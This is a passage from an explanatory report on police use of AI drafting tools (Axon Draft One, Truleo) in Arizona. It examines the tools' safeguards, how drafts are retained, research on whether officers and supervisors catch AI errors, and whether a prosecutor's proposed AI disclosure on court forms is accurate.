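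Drafts can also omit speech in other languages. Oklahoma City police told the COPS Office about a draft that included an English-speaking victim's words but none from the other person, who spoke no English. Axon's documents are inconsistent on whether this has changed. The May 2026 guide states that Draft One supports only English and instructs officers to translate aloud, but the undated product card lists support for audio that mixes English and Spanish.

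### How Truleo works

Truleo, a South Carolina company, makes a report-writing tool called Field Notes. Its software also reviews body-camera footage to assess how officers behave. To use Field Notes, an officer phones a secure number from the field and leaves voice notes while the details are fresh, according to Truleo's December 2024 press release, *First law enforcement agency in Texas to use AI-powered police officer assistant*. The software transcribes the notes, corrects mistakes and polishes the text. The officer can review and edit the notes on the patrol car's laptop.

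The officer can also add the body-camera recording, which the software uses to suggest improvements. In an earlier release from October 2024, Truleo described the camera transcript as a supplement to the officer's voice message. The company runs the tool on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers language models from several developers, but the release does not name the model.

Field Notes also prompts the officer for information that the type of incident usually requires. Anthony Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, told the COPS Office that on a domestic call the software prompts officers for information about children, names, birth dates and injuries. He said officers must review the report, fill in what is missing and sign off on its accuracy before submitting it.

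The officer supplies the facts, but software that turns a spoken note into polished prose has to choose words and may reorder events, and either can change the meaning. Truleo therefore overstates the case when it claims in its December release that "the report is generated by the officer's voice, not AI". The public descriptions of Truleo are two years old and come largely from its own publicity, so the version that Arizona troopers use now may work differently.

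### A recording or the officer's own account

In a dictated narrative, a statement like "I smelled alcohol" should come from what the trooper dictated. The main danger from the software is that it changes or adds something while tidying the notes. The trooper's memory can also be wrong, and a dictated account has no built-in check on it.

A recording provides that check, because a supervisor or defence lawyer can play it and compare it with the report. But agencies told the COPS Office that drafts made from recordings also include speech the officer did not notice or does not remember hearing. This may make the report fuller, though it means the officer is signing for something he or she knows only from the recording. Transcription also adds errors, which Axon acknowledges can include misheard words and misspellings.

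The two products now overlap, since Draft One accepts dictated details and Truleo accepts transcripts. A commissioner can't tell where the facts came from if a disclosure gives only the product's name. The trooper in the DUI case attributed the facts "solely" to the officer's account, which is consistent with a report dictated without a transcript, but DPS has not said whether the trooper added a transcript.

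### The safeguards, and who controls them

Draft One has several features intended to make officers read what they sign. The agency decides whether to use most of them.

An agency can have the software plant absurd sentences in each draft. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer cannot copy or submit the narrative until these sentences are removed. This will stop an officer who doesn't read the draft at all, but it is a poor test of careful reading, because an officer who spots the squirrels at a glance could still miss a wrong street name.

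An agency can also require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, or only warn those who change fewer. Deleting a planted error does not count towards the total, but moving words around does. An officer could therefore reach the threshold without checking any facts, and an officer whose draft was already accurate would still have to change it.

The signed statement has default wording that agencies can replace. The Gilbert disclosure, as ABC15 quoted it, matches Axon's default word for word but lacks the default's final sentence, which offers to testify to the report's accuracy. So the wording that gave Fenzel too little information was apparently Axon's standard text. Gilbert could switch to MCAO's sample disclosure by changing a setting.

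An officer working in Axon Evidence can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software requires a signature.

A separate setting controls the label that tells readers AI was involved. In May 2024 Axon told police in Lafayette, Indiana, that reports would have this label in a header or footer by default, and that the department could "easily turn this off". Lafayette did so, according to emails and settings that Mother Jones obtained, and police in Fort Collins, Colorado, also disabled the footer. The 2026 guide lists headers and footers as options the agency can configure. Officers can delete the label from an individual draft, but the system still logs that they used Draft One.

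Another default blocks Draft One altogether when the officer enters a felony charge or an arrest. The Gilbert case involved both, so the department had presumably lifted those restrictions, though the officer may instead have entered different details. Axon's log records the details entered with each request, so an administrator can see if someone was blocked and then changed the incident type to get around the restriction.

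Checking a draft against the video also requires permission to watch it. When an agency creates a new type of user account in Axon Evidence, those users can by default read transcripts and generate drafts, but an administrator has to separately allow them to watch the footage.

Public records that Mother Jones collected in 2025 suggest that many departments did not use the stricter settings. Of the seven that responded to its requests, six had turned off the features that required officers to review drafts. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required a minimum amount of editing but let officers bypass the requirement. Nearly all seven had also chosen not to block the use of Draft One for particular types of crime. South Jordan's officers used Draft One for more than 900 reports between September 2024 and April 2025, on matters from welfare checks to kidnapping.

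Seven departments is a small sample, and they may have changed their settings since. A department that turns off these features can still require review through its own policy, as Gilbert and DPS do. The software then doesn't enforce the rule, so the department depends on officers and supervisors to follow it. Gilbert's statement to ABC15 described its review policy but did not mention planted errors or minimum edits.

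### Which records survive

Until December 2025, Axon did not keep the original draft that its software produced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported in July 2025 that this was deliberate. An Axon representative compared the practice to word processing, where nobody expects an officer to save every version. EFF rejected the comparison because a person using a word processor is the only author, whereas Draft One writes the text that the officer then revises. EFF has the better argument, because a reader of the final report can't tell what the officer changed or failed to change.

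Axon then added an option for US state and local police to keep these drafts. In its release notes, Axon (2025) linked the change to new legislation that requires agencies to retain them. The option is off by default. An agency that turns it on can keep drafts indefinitely or, in Axon Evidence, have the system delete them along with the recordings they are based on. Administrators can download a draft as a plain text file.

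The system saves only the first, unedited draft, and none of the officer's intermediate edits. Someone with that draft and the final report could see what the officer changed overall. They could also check the draft against the recording for details that nobody said.

Even then, the record would be incomplete, because Axon does not store what the officer dictated or typed before the model wrote the draft. If the draft mentions bloodshot eyes and the recording does not, the detail may have come from the officer's notes or from the model, and the surviving text is not enough to tell which. The log helps a little because it shows whether the officer added anything at this stage. If the officer added nothing, and the detail is not in the report's other fields, the software is the likely source.

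The log also identifies the user and the recordings, and preserves the full text of the statement that the officer signed. Agencies can therefore see which officers used Draft One and when, even if their reports have no label. This is harder for people outside the agency to find out. A police captain in Lafayette wrote to Axon in July 2024 that he could "almost guarantee" that Draft One reports had played a part in plea deals. When Mother Jones asked the department to identify those cases, the department could not find a list.

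Truleo did not say in its 2024 press releases whether it or its customers keep the officer's voice notes and the first draft. This matters in the DUI case because, if the trooper dictated the report, the "original account" that Fenzel found missing may once have existed as a recording. Neither DPS nor Truleo has said publicly whether any recording still exists.

### Arizona's state troopers

Before using AI to write reports, DPS joined Truleo and Arizona State University in October 2024 in a field study of AI for reviewing body-camera footage, according to the Arizona Department of Administration's *State of Arizona Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2025). The software checked, among other things, whether troopers introduced themselves, explained what they were doing and tried to calm a situation. DPS's director, Colonel Jeffrey Glover, said in Truleo's *Recognizing Police Professionalism*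 that taking part showed a commitment to using technology to cut administrative time.

By the time of the DUI arrest two years later, troopers were also using Truleo to draft reports. DPS has not announced when they started or how many do so. Raul Garcia of DPS told Pereira and Watts that department policy allows AI only as an aid in preparing the narrative, and that troopers must complete department-approved training before using the tool. He did not describe the training.

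The policy's requirement to check each draft against body-camera footage is particularly useful for Truleo, because the footage is an independent source and the narrative may otherwise rest on memory. But checking uses up some of the time that dictation saves. It is not publicly known whether the trooper in the DUI case followed the policy.

### Gilbert and Phoenix

Gilbert's review requirement is in the police department's General Order 1201.40. The department said in its statement that Draft One bases narratives on both body-camera recordings and officers' input. Some details in the domestic violence narrative could therefore have come from the Gilbert officer and the rest from the recorded interviews with the family. The disclosure did not show which details came from which source.

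Phoenix is still deciding whether to adopt Draft One. Its trial of the software ends on 31 December 2026 and covers patrol officers in the Mountain View Precinct, the Family Investigations Bureau and the Assaults Unit, ABC15 reports. The trial goes beyond minor incidents because the investigative units handle assault and family cases, which can lead to serious charges and often depend on what each person said.

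City Councilwoman Ann O'Brien, who chairs the council's public safety subcommittee, pushed for the trial because of a shortage of officers. She said writing reports can take hours of a shift, leaving less time to answer calls.

Phoenix has adopted some of the stricter safeguards. Officers must generate drafts from real recordings and cannot use the option to work from dictation alone. According to O'Brien, every draft contains a planted error, and officers must correct the draft and sign a statement that it is accurate before it enters the records system. O'Brien said the error ensures that officers "can't just check a box", which is true but only a limited assurance.

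The department will track patrol overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, how often officers activate their cameras, and the time they spend writing reports. For investigations, it will track two kinds of overtime, case outcomes and writing time. None of the published measures includes errors in the drafts or the finished reports. Case outcomes might eventually reveal a serious problem, but many cases from the three-month trial will still be open when it ends. Phoenix could therefore learn that Draft One saves time without learning whether the reports are as accurate as before. After the trial, the department will decide whether to extend it or expand use of the software.

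### Pima County and Sahuarita

Agencies around Tucson also use both products, though their cases go to other prosecutors, not MCAO. The Pima County Sheriff's Department began testing Draft One with 20 deputies at the start of 2025. Captain Derek Ogden told Fox News that deputies cannot submit the first draft as their report and must check that it is accurate and complete. He said the software saves crucial time when deputies go straight from one incident to the next. After a trial he considered successful, the department planned to extend Draft One to corrections officers in the jail.

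The police in Sahuarita, a town in Pima County, chose Truleo. Chief John Noland, who leads 67 sworn officers, told KGUN 9's *Sahuarita Police first in Pima County to use AI assistant tool* that "everything comes down to time". The department planned to train its officers in phases, and Noland expected full adoption to take several months to a year.

Besides voice-generated reports, Truleo's announcement of its deal with Sahuarita listed automated review of all body-camera footage and answers to spoken questions about department policy and state law. Noland also presented the system as a way to hold officers accountable and earn public trust. That argument applies more to the footage review than to the drafting, because having software reword an officer's account doesn't help a reviewer learn what the officer remembered.

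The agencies' main argument for drafting software is that it saves time. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a non-profit at New York University's law school, told Fox News in October 2025 that such tools appeal to departments with tight budgets, but that large, rigorous studies of their benefits did not yet exist.

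## Do officers catch the errors in AI drafts?

Officers catch some errors in AI drafts and miss others, but nobody has published a count of the errors that remain in filed reports. This matters in Maricopa County because the Gilbert officer's disclosure, MCAO's sample wording and DPS policy all depend on an officer having read and corrected the draft.

### What officers report about Truleo

Researchers at Arizona State University held 35 focus-group interviews with 78 officers and 15 sergeants at three agencies that use Truleo, the product in the DUI case. Participants described omitted words, misheard words and statements attributed to the wrong speaker.

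Small mistakes of this kind can be serious. A missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and a wrong name can attribute a victim's words to a suspect. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI tools that analyse police video, counts another speaker's threats among the worst things such a tool could attribute to a suspect. Software seems more likely to confuse speakers when it works from a body-camera transcript than when one officer dictates the report alone.

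The interviews show that Truleo's drafts contain errors and that officers correct some of them. But officers can describe only the errors they noticed, so the interviews can't show how often officers sign a report with a mistake still in it.

### What supervisors notice

DPS and Gilbert both require a supervisor to approve each report after the officer finishes it. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, worked with colleagues to test how experienced supervisors judge AI-assisted reports. They recruited 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of about 22 years approving reports. The reviewers rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

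The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying which reports were AI-assisted. That is not a failure in itself, since supervisors are not normally asked to spot AI. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by an amount that Adams equates to a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, and still approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

The reviewers would have sent back nearly four in five reports, so they weren't approving them automatically. That rate is in line with earlier estimates of how often real supervisors reject a first attempt. But the reviewers' doubts about accuracy did not lead them to send back more of the AI-assisted reports. The ACLU draws the hopeful conclusion from the study that experienced police managers are not fooled by polished AI prose. The reviewers' ratings support that conclusion, but their approval decisions don't, and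 approval puts a report into the official record.

The accuracy finding is suggestive but not strong. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). But the researchers compared the reports on six measures, and with six independent tests, at least one would reach that level by chance about a fifth of the time. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, but scores for the same report tend to rise and fall together, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The sample of twenty reports is also small. The ratings reflect how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, rather than a count of errors against a recording.

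Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* reported more favourable results, but on different measures. In that study, 24 outside experts rated 59 officer-only narratives and 59 Draft One narratives, again without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, Draft One's narratives scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two kinds scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

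The five qualities did not include factual accuracy. Completeness comes closest, but a reader who has only the narrative can't know what it leaves out. Axon says its careful calibration of the software ensures that narratives "remain factual and reliable", but this study did not test that claim.

Whether supervisors know AI is in use may also matter. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed officers and supervisors in a department that had just taken part in a trial of an AI writing tool. The supervisors thought reports had become noticeably better and more complete. Adams's 92 reviewers, who did not know which reports involved AI, saw no reliable overall improvement.

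### What the time studies suggest

If officers checked drafts carefully, checking should take up some of the time that the software saves. The best test of the software's overall effect on writing time is a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The software made no significant difference, and an analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

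The main estimate was very imprecise because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. Among reports that took less than an hour, the difference was under half a minute, and the margin of error allows for a saving of at most about three minutes.

The trial did not measure correction time separately, so it can't show that corrections used up the savings. The paper suggests other explanations, including that many officers already use templates and that much of the work in a report is data entry, which the software did not do. Anchorage, Alaska, provides more direct evidence. Police there dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reported their deputy chief as saying that the time officers spent reviewing reports had cut into the savings.

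Axon has advertised a time saving of 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, and such estimates are unreliable. In Boehme and colleagues' survey, 48% of the officers who had used the tool reported saving time.

If Phoenix finds at the end of its trial that writing times have fallen sharply, one possible explanation is that officers are not replaying much of their recordings to check the drafts. Replaying a 40-minute recording takes 40 minutes, or 20 at double speed.

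### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output and check it less than one should. In a well-known demonstration, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that alerted them to events. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event that the instruments plainly showed.

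On the events that the aid missed, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Both groups did the same task with the same accurate instruments, so the aid seems to have made students look at the instruments less.

The percentages can't be applied to police. The students were monitoring dials in real time and had nothing at stake. An officer reads a text afterwards, was present at the events, can replay the recording and may have to testify, all of which should help the officer catch errors. But an officer at the end of a shift is tired and in a hurry, and may have read dozens of good drafts before one with an error.

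The result also concerns things the aid failed to mention, so it is most relevant to facts missing from a draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that reading a document can't reveal what it omits, because nothing on the page points to the gap. The only way to find an omission is to redo the work. An officer has an advantage over a lawyer because he or she may remember what is missing. A supervisor who reads only the finished narrative doesn't have that advantage.

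Research on people editing AI text is closer to what officers do. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised AI-written audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers. One draft included an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. For another video, most editors restored an instruction that was conspicuously missing from the draft. Editors could find an obvious gap, but most missed a wrong detail in a fluent sentence, even though they had the video.

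Experienced professionals can still miss errors in AI drafts. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a small test in which journalists edited AI-written scripts for short news videos. The finished scripts still had six major errors, four of which came from the AI. One script had a nonsensical line about "training railings". When an editor asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Neither study involved police or sworn statements, and an officer who could face cross-examination has more reason to be careful.

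Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, expects officers to check drafts less carefully over time. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that he told a police chiefs' conference in October 2026 that an officer may check every detail of the first few drafts but, after dozens that seem accurate, stop reading closely enough to catch an invented fact. This is a lawyer's prediction, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the flight experiment, in which the aid was reliable enough to be trusted.

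Officers can learn how far to trust the software only if someone tells them what they missed, and few agencies seem to provide that feedback. None of the seven agencies that researchers studied in 2025 had continuing training or scheduled accuracy audits. There are exceptions, such as Boulder, Colorado, where police told the COPS Office that they planned to compare a sample of reports with the footage every month. In a poll by the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, 44% of agencies had given no one AI-specific training. The respondents were apparently attendees at a police accreditation conference, and their agencies are probably more careful than most.

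### A false threat in an Australian draft

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026), an article for The Conversation, gives an example from Australia of the kind of error an officer has to catch. Australia's ABC News reported in October that a Draft One narrative said a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed it, the woman said on the body-camera footage that there were "no threats or anything like that".

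A supervisor reading only the narrative would have no reason to question the false sentence. The woman did talk about threats, but the draft turned her denial into an accusation. The accusation also fits the rest of the story, since a reader might expect earlier threats in a case involving a woman and a hidden gun.

How an officer could have caught the mistake depends on where it arose, which is not public. If the transcription software dropped the word "no", the transcript would have contained the same mistake, and the officer could have caught it only by checking the audio or remembering what was said. If the transcript was right and the language model introduced the mistake, comparing the draft with the transcript would have been enough.

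In Maricopa County, a sentence like this could change the outcome of an initial appearance. Fenzel rejected the Gilbert felony partly because the narrative described no specific threats. A commissioner who read that a suspect had a hidden gun and had threatened a woman's life would have good grounds for strict release conditions.

Agencies can have Draft One plant absurd sentences in its drafts, but catching these is a much easier test than catching the Australian error, which required knowing what one woman said on one occasion. Police in Warren, Michigan, showed the Detroit station WXYZ a planted sentence in which a suspect has an alibi "involving a time loop". Anyone can tell that sentence is false without knowing the case. The same is true of a real error in Heber City, Utah, where Draft One picked up the audio of a Disney film and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Sims reports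 in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that the officer editing the draft removed the error before filing.

The Australian officer caught the error, which shows that checking against footage can work. But the officer was testing the software on a past case and was presumably looking for mistakes. A patrol officer with a report due before the initial appearance may not check as carefully.

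### What a draft does to the officer's memory

An officer can check a draft against the recording or memory, but reading the draft may change what the officer remembers. The ACLU, quoted in Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*, therefore argues that officers should record what they remember "before they are contaminated" by the software's version.

It is well established that wording can change what people remember seeing. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said they had seen broken glass, against 14% of those who had heard "hit", though the film showed none. A full first-person narrative, written as if by the officer, could plausibly have a larger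 effect than one verb in a question. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with officers and AI drafts.

If the effect does occur, it undermines the check even when the officer is honest. An officer reads that the driver was unsteady, comes to remember him that way, and truthfully confirms that the report matches his or her recollection, which is what the Gilbert officer's disclosure affirmed. The recording can settle whether the driver was unsteady if it shows him walking, but the officer's memory is the only evidence of a smell or of what the officer feared at the time.

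A draft based on a recording can also remind an officer of things that really happened, which is useful because memory is unreliable even without AI. Whether the draft helps or harms depends on how accurate it is, and officers are least likely to resist errors that are fluently written.

An officer who dictates to Truleo gives an account before seeing any text from the software, so the dictation records the officer's memory before the draft can influence it. The details that an officer adds to Draft One before generating a draft could serve the same purpose if Axon stored them.

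### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number is the rate of false or misleading statements that remain in filed reports after an officer and a supervisor have finished with an AI draft. *From Weapons to Events* points out that police have judged these tools on user acceptance and time saved, not on whether the output matches the evidence. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a typical example written by one drafting system's developers, reports that officers rated the system's drafts 4.46 out of 5 and claimed to save about 22 minutes a report.

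Errors in reports written without AI need counting too, because officers misremember and mishear people. If AI-assisted reports contained fewer mistakes, the case for using them would be strong even if officers missed many of the software's errors. Adams's study weakly suggests that AI-assisted reports contain more mistakes, but it compares impressions rather than counts of errors.

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement and Report Generation* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), an independent study in England, looked more directly at the text. It evaluated a tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn video interviews with domestic abuse victims into written statements. The study found small errors and omissions, including some details the AI had invented. The tool helped people who had difficulty writing statements, but experienced officers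 wrote better ones, and extra quality checks took up some of the time saved. The developers have since revised the early version that was tested. In Hertfordshire, the witness also had to agree to the wording and sign the statement, a safeguard that an Arizona police narrative lacks.

Measuring the error rate would be laborious but not difficult. Researchers would need the recording, the original draft and the filed report for a few hundred cases. They could count the errors in each draft, see how many the officer removed, and then count the errors in reports written without AI. An agency that turns on Draft One's setting to keep original drafts could do this study on its own cases.

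## Would the proposed disclosure be accurate, and would it satisfy the court?

MCAO's sample disclosure would be accurate for an officer who wrote a report and then had a chatbot fix the grammar. If an officer instead accepted a Draft One narrative built from body-camera audio, at least one sentence in the disclosure would probably be untrue. Commissioner Fenzel would learn more from it about what the AI was used for than from the two disclosures he criticised, but he would still not have the officer's original account. These are judgements about the wording, since there is no known ruling on a report that used it.

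### Could an officer truthfully sign it?

Some officers use general-purpose chatbots to organise their notes or fix their grammar, according to *Your officers are already using AI for reports* (2026) by Dowd, a retired New Jersey police chief. Others dictate to Truleo or start from a Draft One narrative. The table checks each sentence of MCAO's wording against these three uses.

| What the officer would state | Chatbot fixed the grammar | Truleo wrote up dictated notes | Draft One wrote from audio |
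|---|---|---|---|
| AI was "solely" a writing aid | True | Debatable | Probably false |
| The officer provided all the facts | True | True, if the officer added no camera transcript | May be false |
| AI did not establish facts or reach conclusions | True, if the chatbot added nothing | True, if the software added nothing | True only if the officer confirmed every fact and conclusion |
| The officer verified the final report | True after a comparison with the officer's own text | True after a check against memory or footage | True after a check against the recording |
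| The officer accepts full responsibility | True | True | True |

The first sentence, about an "administrative writing aid", describes grammar correction well. *Police AI Policies*, a model policy for police departments, treats spelling and grammar correction as "purely administrative" tasks that need no special rules, but it covers AI that creates or helps create police reports, as Truleo and Draft One do.

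A Truleo user could defend the proposed disclosure as accurate, because the officer has already given a full account by voice, and "organization" and "narrative clarity" might cover turning that account into paragraphs. But a reader who saw the words "grammar" and "formatting" would probably not guess that software had composed the sentences.

With Draft One, the officer may not have given any account before the software wrote one. The software selects facts from the recording and chooses their order and phrasing. In Warren, Michigan, officers have to write only 10% of each narrative themselves. When a reporter in WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* suggested to the city's police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, that AI did the bulk of the writing, he called that "a fair statement" and added that officers must still attest that the report represents their perspective. An officer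 working that way could honestly sign the attestation Hawkins described, but not MCAO's proposed disclosure.

The claim that all the facts "were provided by me" is also doubtful for Draft One. An Oklahoma City sergeant quoted in ABC News' *Police officers are using AI to write crime reports* praised a draft as completely accurate, although it included the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. Another officer had mentioned it, and the microphone had picked it up. The colour arguably "derived from" the sergeant's investigation, as MCAO's sentence also requires, but he had not provided it. Changing "provided by me" to "confirmed by me" would make the claim accurate for any officer who had confirmed the facts.

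The third sentence could be untrue with any of these tools. Dowd warns that AI tends to produce stock police phrases such as "the subject was evasive" and "I feared for my safety", which are conclusions rather than observed facts. If a chatbot adds one while improving the style and the officer leaves it in, AI has helped formulate a conclusion.

Light editing can also remove facts, which would make the officer's assurance of completeness wrong. Dowd imagines a vehicle stop in which the officer noted shaking hands and glances toward the centre console, but the AI-polished report mentions only "nervous behavior".

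### Would it answer the commissioner's question?

In both cases, Fenzel had too little information about how much generative AI had contributed. In the DUI case, he also lacked the officer's original account. The table compares the three disclosures on those two points.

| | State trooper | Gilbert officer | MCAO's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the product | Yes, Truleo | Yes, Draft One | No |
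| Explains what the AI was for | No | No | Yes |
| Sets limits on the AI's role | Only by attributing all facts to the officer | No | Yes |
| Gives the source of the facts | The officer's account | The officer's recollection | The officer's investigation |
| Confirms that the officer reviewed the text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies the original account or draft | No | No | No |

MCAO's text adds a stated purpose and limits. If Fenzel believed it, he could treat the factual allegations as the officer's own and the software's contribution as minor. This improves on "generated with assistance from", which could describe anything from a spelling check to a complete draft.

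Without the product's name, though, a commissioner would find it harder to work out whether the narrative began as dictation, a recording or the officer's own writing. A court also needs to know what the officer asked the tool to do. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* reports that an agent in the Chicago immigration case gave ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images and asked it for a narrative. Another officer might use ChatGPT only to correct commas.

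MCAO's wording would probably fare better under the Gilbert order's reasoning than under the DUI order's, since the sample at least addresses the extent of AI use. The trooper's assurance about the source of the facts did not satisfy Fenzel, and a longer assurance of the same kind might not either, especially once he had seen identical wording in a dozen other reports.

Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, told a conference audience to prepare for three questions, according to Police1: who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agency can prove how it was created. MCAO's text addresses review, but only on the officer's word. It lists what the AI helped with but does not identify who composed the first version, and it includes no proof of how the report was created.

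### A disclosure that would answer it

Suppose an officer stops a car late at night, arrests the driver for DUI and has 38 minutes of body-camera footage. The officer uses Draft One. With MCAO's wording, the report would end by describing the software as a writing aid. A better model is LSU's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Responsibility Statement*, a Louisiana State University form on which writers name each AI tool and its version and list what they used it for. Adapted to this invented arrest, the ending might read:

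> I used Axon Draft One to write the first draft of this narrative from my body-worn camera's audio. Before it wrote the draft, I typed in two details that are not on the audio: the driver's breath smelled of alcohol, and his eyes were red and watery. I wrote the paragraph about the eye test myself. The software wrote the other paragraphs, and I edited them. I compared the whole narrative with the recording and corrected one error. The draft stated that the driver had drunk four beers, but he said two. I have attached my typed notes and the unedited draft.

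A commissioner could see from this which paragraphs the software wrote and where the facts came from. The attached notes would include the smell and the red eyes in the officer's own words. The correction also shows that the officer did some checking, which a standard sentence can't show.

The officer would need to save a copy of the typed notes ahead of time, since Axon does not store them. The agency would have to keep original drafts, and the court would have to accept attachments with Form IV. A Truleo user could attach a transcript of the dictation instead, if the agency had kept it.

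Writing this paragraph and saving the notes might take five minutes, and replaying the recording at double speed to check the narrative would take another 19. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a saving of 15 minutes, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. In Pima County, a deputy showed Fox News how a 30-minute report could take five, a saving of 25. The 24 minutes of added work would be more than the Fort Collins saving and nearly all of the Pima County one.

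The fuller version adds only five minutes of that time, however. An officer who signs MCAO's sample also states that they have verified the report, and DPS already requires troopers to compare each draft with the footage. If the fuller version seems to take half an hour longer, the officer has probably been signing the shorter one without doing the check.

It would be simpler for officers to write the short probable cause statement on Form IV without AI and use the software only for the longer departmental report. The commissioner would then have no AI-written narrative to weigh at the initial appearance. Writing the statement before reading any AI draft would also preserve a record of what the officer remembered.

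### What a false or careless disclosure could lead to

At trial, a defence lawyer could question the officer about who wrote the narrative, what the software added and why parts of it differ from the recording. "The software does not testify," Atstupenas told the chiefs. An officer who had described Draft One as "solely" a writing aid would have to explain why Axon's log and the saved draft show that the software wrote the first version. The lawyer could then attack the officer's honesty even if the narrative's account of the arrest was entirely accurate.

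Axon's founder, Rick Smith, told ABC News that prosecutors "never want to get an officer on the stand" who blames the AI for the report. It can be just as awkward to have no record separating the AI's writing from the officer's. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the defence lawyers Scott Skier and Nellie L. King challenge officers' credibility on that ground, according to Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*.

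An officer who signs a false statement can also damage other cases, because American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that a police witness is unreliable. Prosecutors may therefore have to disclose the false statement whenever that officer is a witness. Atstupenas warned that they may also limit the officer's ability to testify, which can threaten a career. The original draft may also favour the defendant, for example if it includes a suspect's denial that the officer later deleted.

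A careless error can hurt the prosecution too. Fair and Just Prosecution, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, gives the example of an officer who sees contraband in plain view during a traffic stop. If the AI writes that the contraband was in the glove box and nobody corrects the report, a court could rule the search unlawful (Li, 2025, *Fair and Just Prosecution Warns AI in Law Enforcement May Breach Constitution*).

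The main constitutional rule on false statements by police comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Two detectives got a warrant to search Jerome Franks's apartment by swearing that they had personally spoken to two people at his workplace about the clothes he wore. Franks's lawyer said that neither person had spoken to the detectives and asked to call them as witnesses. Delaware's courts refused, holding that a defendant could never challenge the truth of a sworn statement used to get a warrant. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2.

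A defendant who challenges a warrant must first identify the false passage and offer proof that the officer included it deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The judge then sets the passage aside and grants a hearing only if what remains does not establish probable cause. At the hearing, the defendant must prove that the falsehood was more likely than not deliberate or reckless. If the defendant succeeds, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence that police found with it.

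For AI drafts, the test depends on the officer's state of mind, since software has no intentions. An officer who compares a draft with the recording and misses one wrong word has made an innocent mistake or, at worst, been negligent. One who skims because the last 50 drafts were accurate could argue that there was no reason to doubt this one, and a court might well call that negligence. An officer who signs without reading has a much weaker defence, and also knows that the sentence "I personally reviewed the final report" is false.

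But a false disclosure would not necessarily defeat the case under *Franks*. If a judge struck out only the paragraph about AI, the smell of alcohol and the speed of the car would remain. The defendant would have to show that those facts were also false, or persuade the judge to set aside every fact whose source the officer had misdescribed. *Franks* gives the second argument some support, because the alleged lie in that case concerned how the detectives had obtained their information. The false disclosure would be more useful as evidence that the officer had been reckless about the rest of the report.

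*Franks* concerned a search warrant, so it would apply most directly if police used an AI-drafted narrative to obtain one, for instance to take a driver's blood. Its reasoning is also relevant to the initial appearance. The Court acknowledged that its rule left "a broad field where the magistrate is the sole protection", namely cases in which police had been merely negligent in checking or recording facts. Errors that an officer carelessly leaves in an AI draft are mostly negligence of this kind, so a later challenge under *Franks* would usually fail. That is a good reason for a commissioner to ask at the initial appearance how the narrative was drafted.

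### Does disclosure penalise honest officers?

Some police leaders object that a signed report belongs to the officer, whatever tool drafted it. "It's not AI's report, it's the officer's report," Captain Jake Hatten of Dearborn Heights, Michigan, told WXYZ. *Franks* gives this view some support. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that a sworn police statement was valid and called a statement "truthful" if the officer believed it or appropriately accepted it as true. By that definition, a sentence that software wrote and an officer properly checked is as truthful as one the officer typed.

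The weak point in the proposed disclosure is the word "appropriately". A language model did not witness the events, so an officer can properly accept its sentence only after checking it. A signature would not be enough for Chief Elvin Barren of Southfield, who told WXYZ that officers should be able to describe events from their own recollection and not depend on AI.

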